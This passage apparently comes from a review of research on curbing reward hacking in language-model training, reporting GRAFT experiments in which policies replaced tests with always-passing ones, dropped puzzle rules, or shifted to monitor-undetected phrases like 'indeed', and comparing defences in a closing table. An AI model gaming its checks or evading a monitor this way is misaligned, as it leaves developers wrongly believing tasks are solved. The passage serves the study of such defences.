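Ward and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B in the number-puzzle environment from *Countdown-Code*. The policy must return a solution and the code that tests it. It can cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the rule that it must use each number once, or swapping in an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first of these. With a penalty for detected hacks, the policy stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its responses, so a developer relying on the monitor would have wrongly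 thought the problem was solved.

With GRAFT, the policy replaced the test in up to 38% of responses during training. After the researchers deleted the forget set, all three kinds of hacking fell almost to zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they added and deleted the same parameters but ignored the monitor, 22% of responses still contained hacks, so the near-elimination of hacking depended on using the monitor to direct the updates.

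The two undetected kinds of hack never became common. Ward and colleagues suggest this is because the policy already earned full reward from the detected kind, so training did little to favour the others. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this protection. An undetected exploit could still spread if the judge accepted it more often than the detected one, and its updates would then change both sets.

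In six toy environments with a model of 135 million parameters, some undetected hacks occurred throughout training, but GRAFT still left less hacking than any other method tried. One environment asks simple questions, such as the colour of a banana, and gives extra reward for words like "actually" and "indeed". The monitor detects "actually" but not "indeed". When trained with a penalty for detected hacks, the policy learned to use "indeed" constantly. GRAFT avoided this, perhaps because the forget set had learned a general habit of adding such words. This test was less clean than the first, however, because the researchers trained the retain set in the same environment with a penalty for detected hacks.

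They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained cheating, and only a fifth of the cheating was labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks, the model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest sessions each cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that prompt, most models cheated on less than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The experiment used one run per method and no reinforcement learning.

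GRAFT often learns the intended task less well than training with a penalty does. Useful skills can end up in the forget set, and if the policy always cheats, it never practises honest work. In two of the toy environments, performance fell almost to zero when the retain set wasn't trained separately. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, acknowledge that they tested only small models and simple monitors, and none of the monitors in the reinforcement-learning runs was a language model. They also chose environments in which penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often a developer would need GRAFT.

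For instruction following, a checklist item built from an observed exploit could serve as the monitor. The judge would still check for self-praise, for example, but a response that failed the check would keep its reward and update only the forget set. The checklist could be incomplete if what the forget set learned from known exploits also covered unknown ones. No experiment has yet tested this with a language-model judge.

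### What each defence needs

| Defence | What developers must know or have in advance | Extra cost | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-derived item | The exploit | Writing the item, one more verdict per response | Either, if the judge applies the item correctly |
| Random dropout of criteria | Nothing about exploits | Almost none | Judge errors tied to a few criteria |
| RubricArmor | Nothing about exploits, but a model that can recognise bad responses | Several rounds of model calls per prompt, once before training | Checklist omissions and vague criteria |
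| CALIF | An original policy that already answers well | Two sample answers per prompt, and at most one extra pass through the original policy per response | Omission of the request itself |
| GRAFT | A monitor that catches some of the hacking, and usually tasks without hacks | New parameters, changes to the training code and a monitor | Either, if the monitor catches related cases |

Only Ward and colleagues compared their method directly with penalising known exploits. An exploit-derived item is still the more direct remedy for an exploit like self-praise, which can fool the judge on every criterion, because dropout and CALIF would hardly affect it. In contrast, a developer can predict that a policy might skip the request and give a near-empty answer, and can reward answering the request before anyone has seen a policy skip it.
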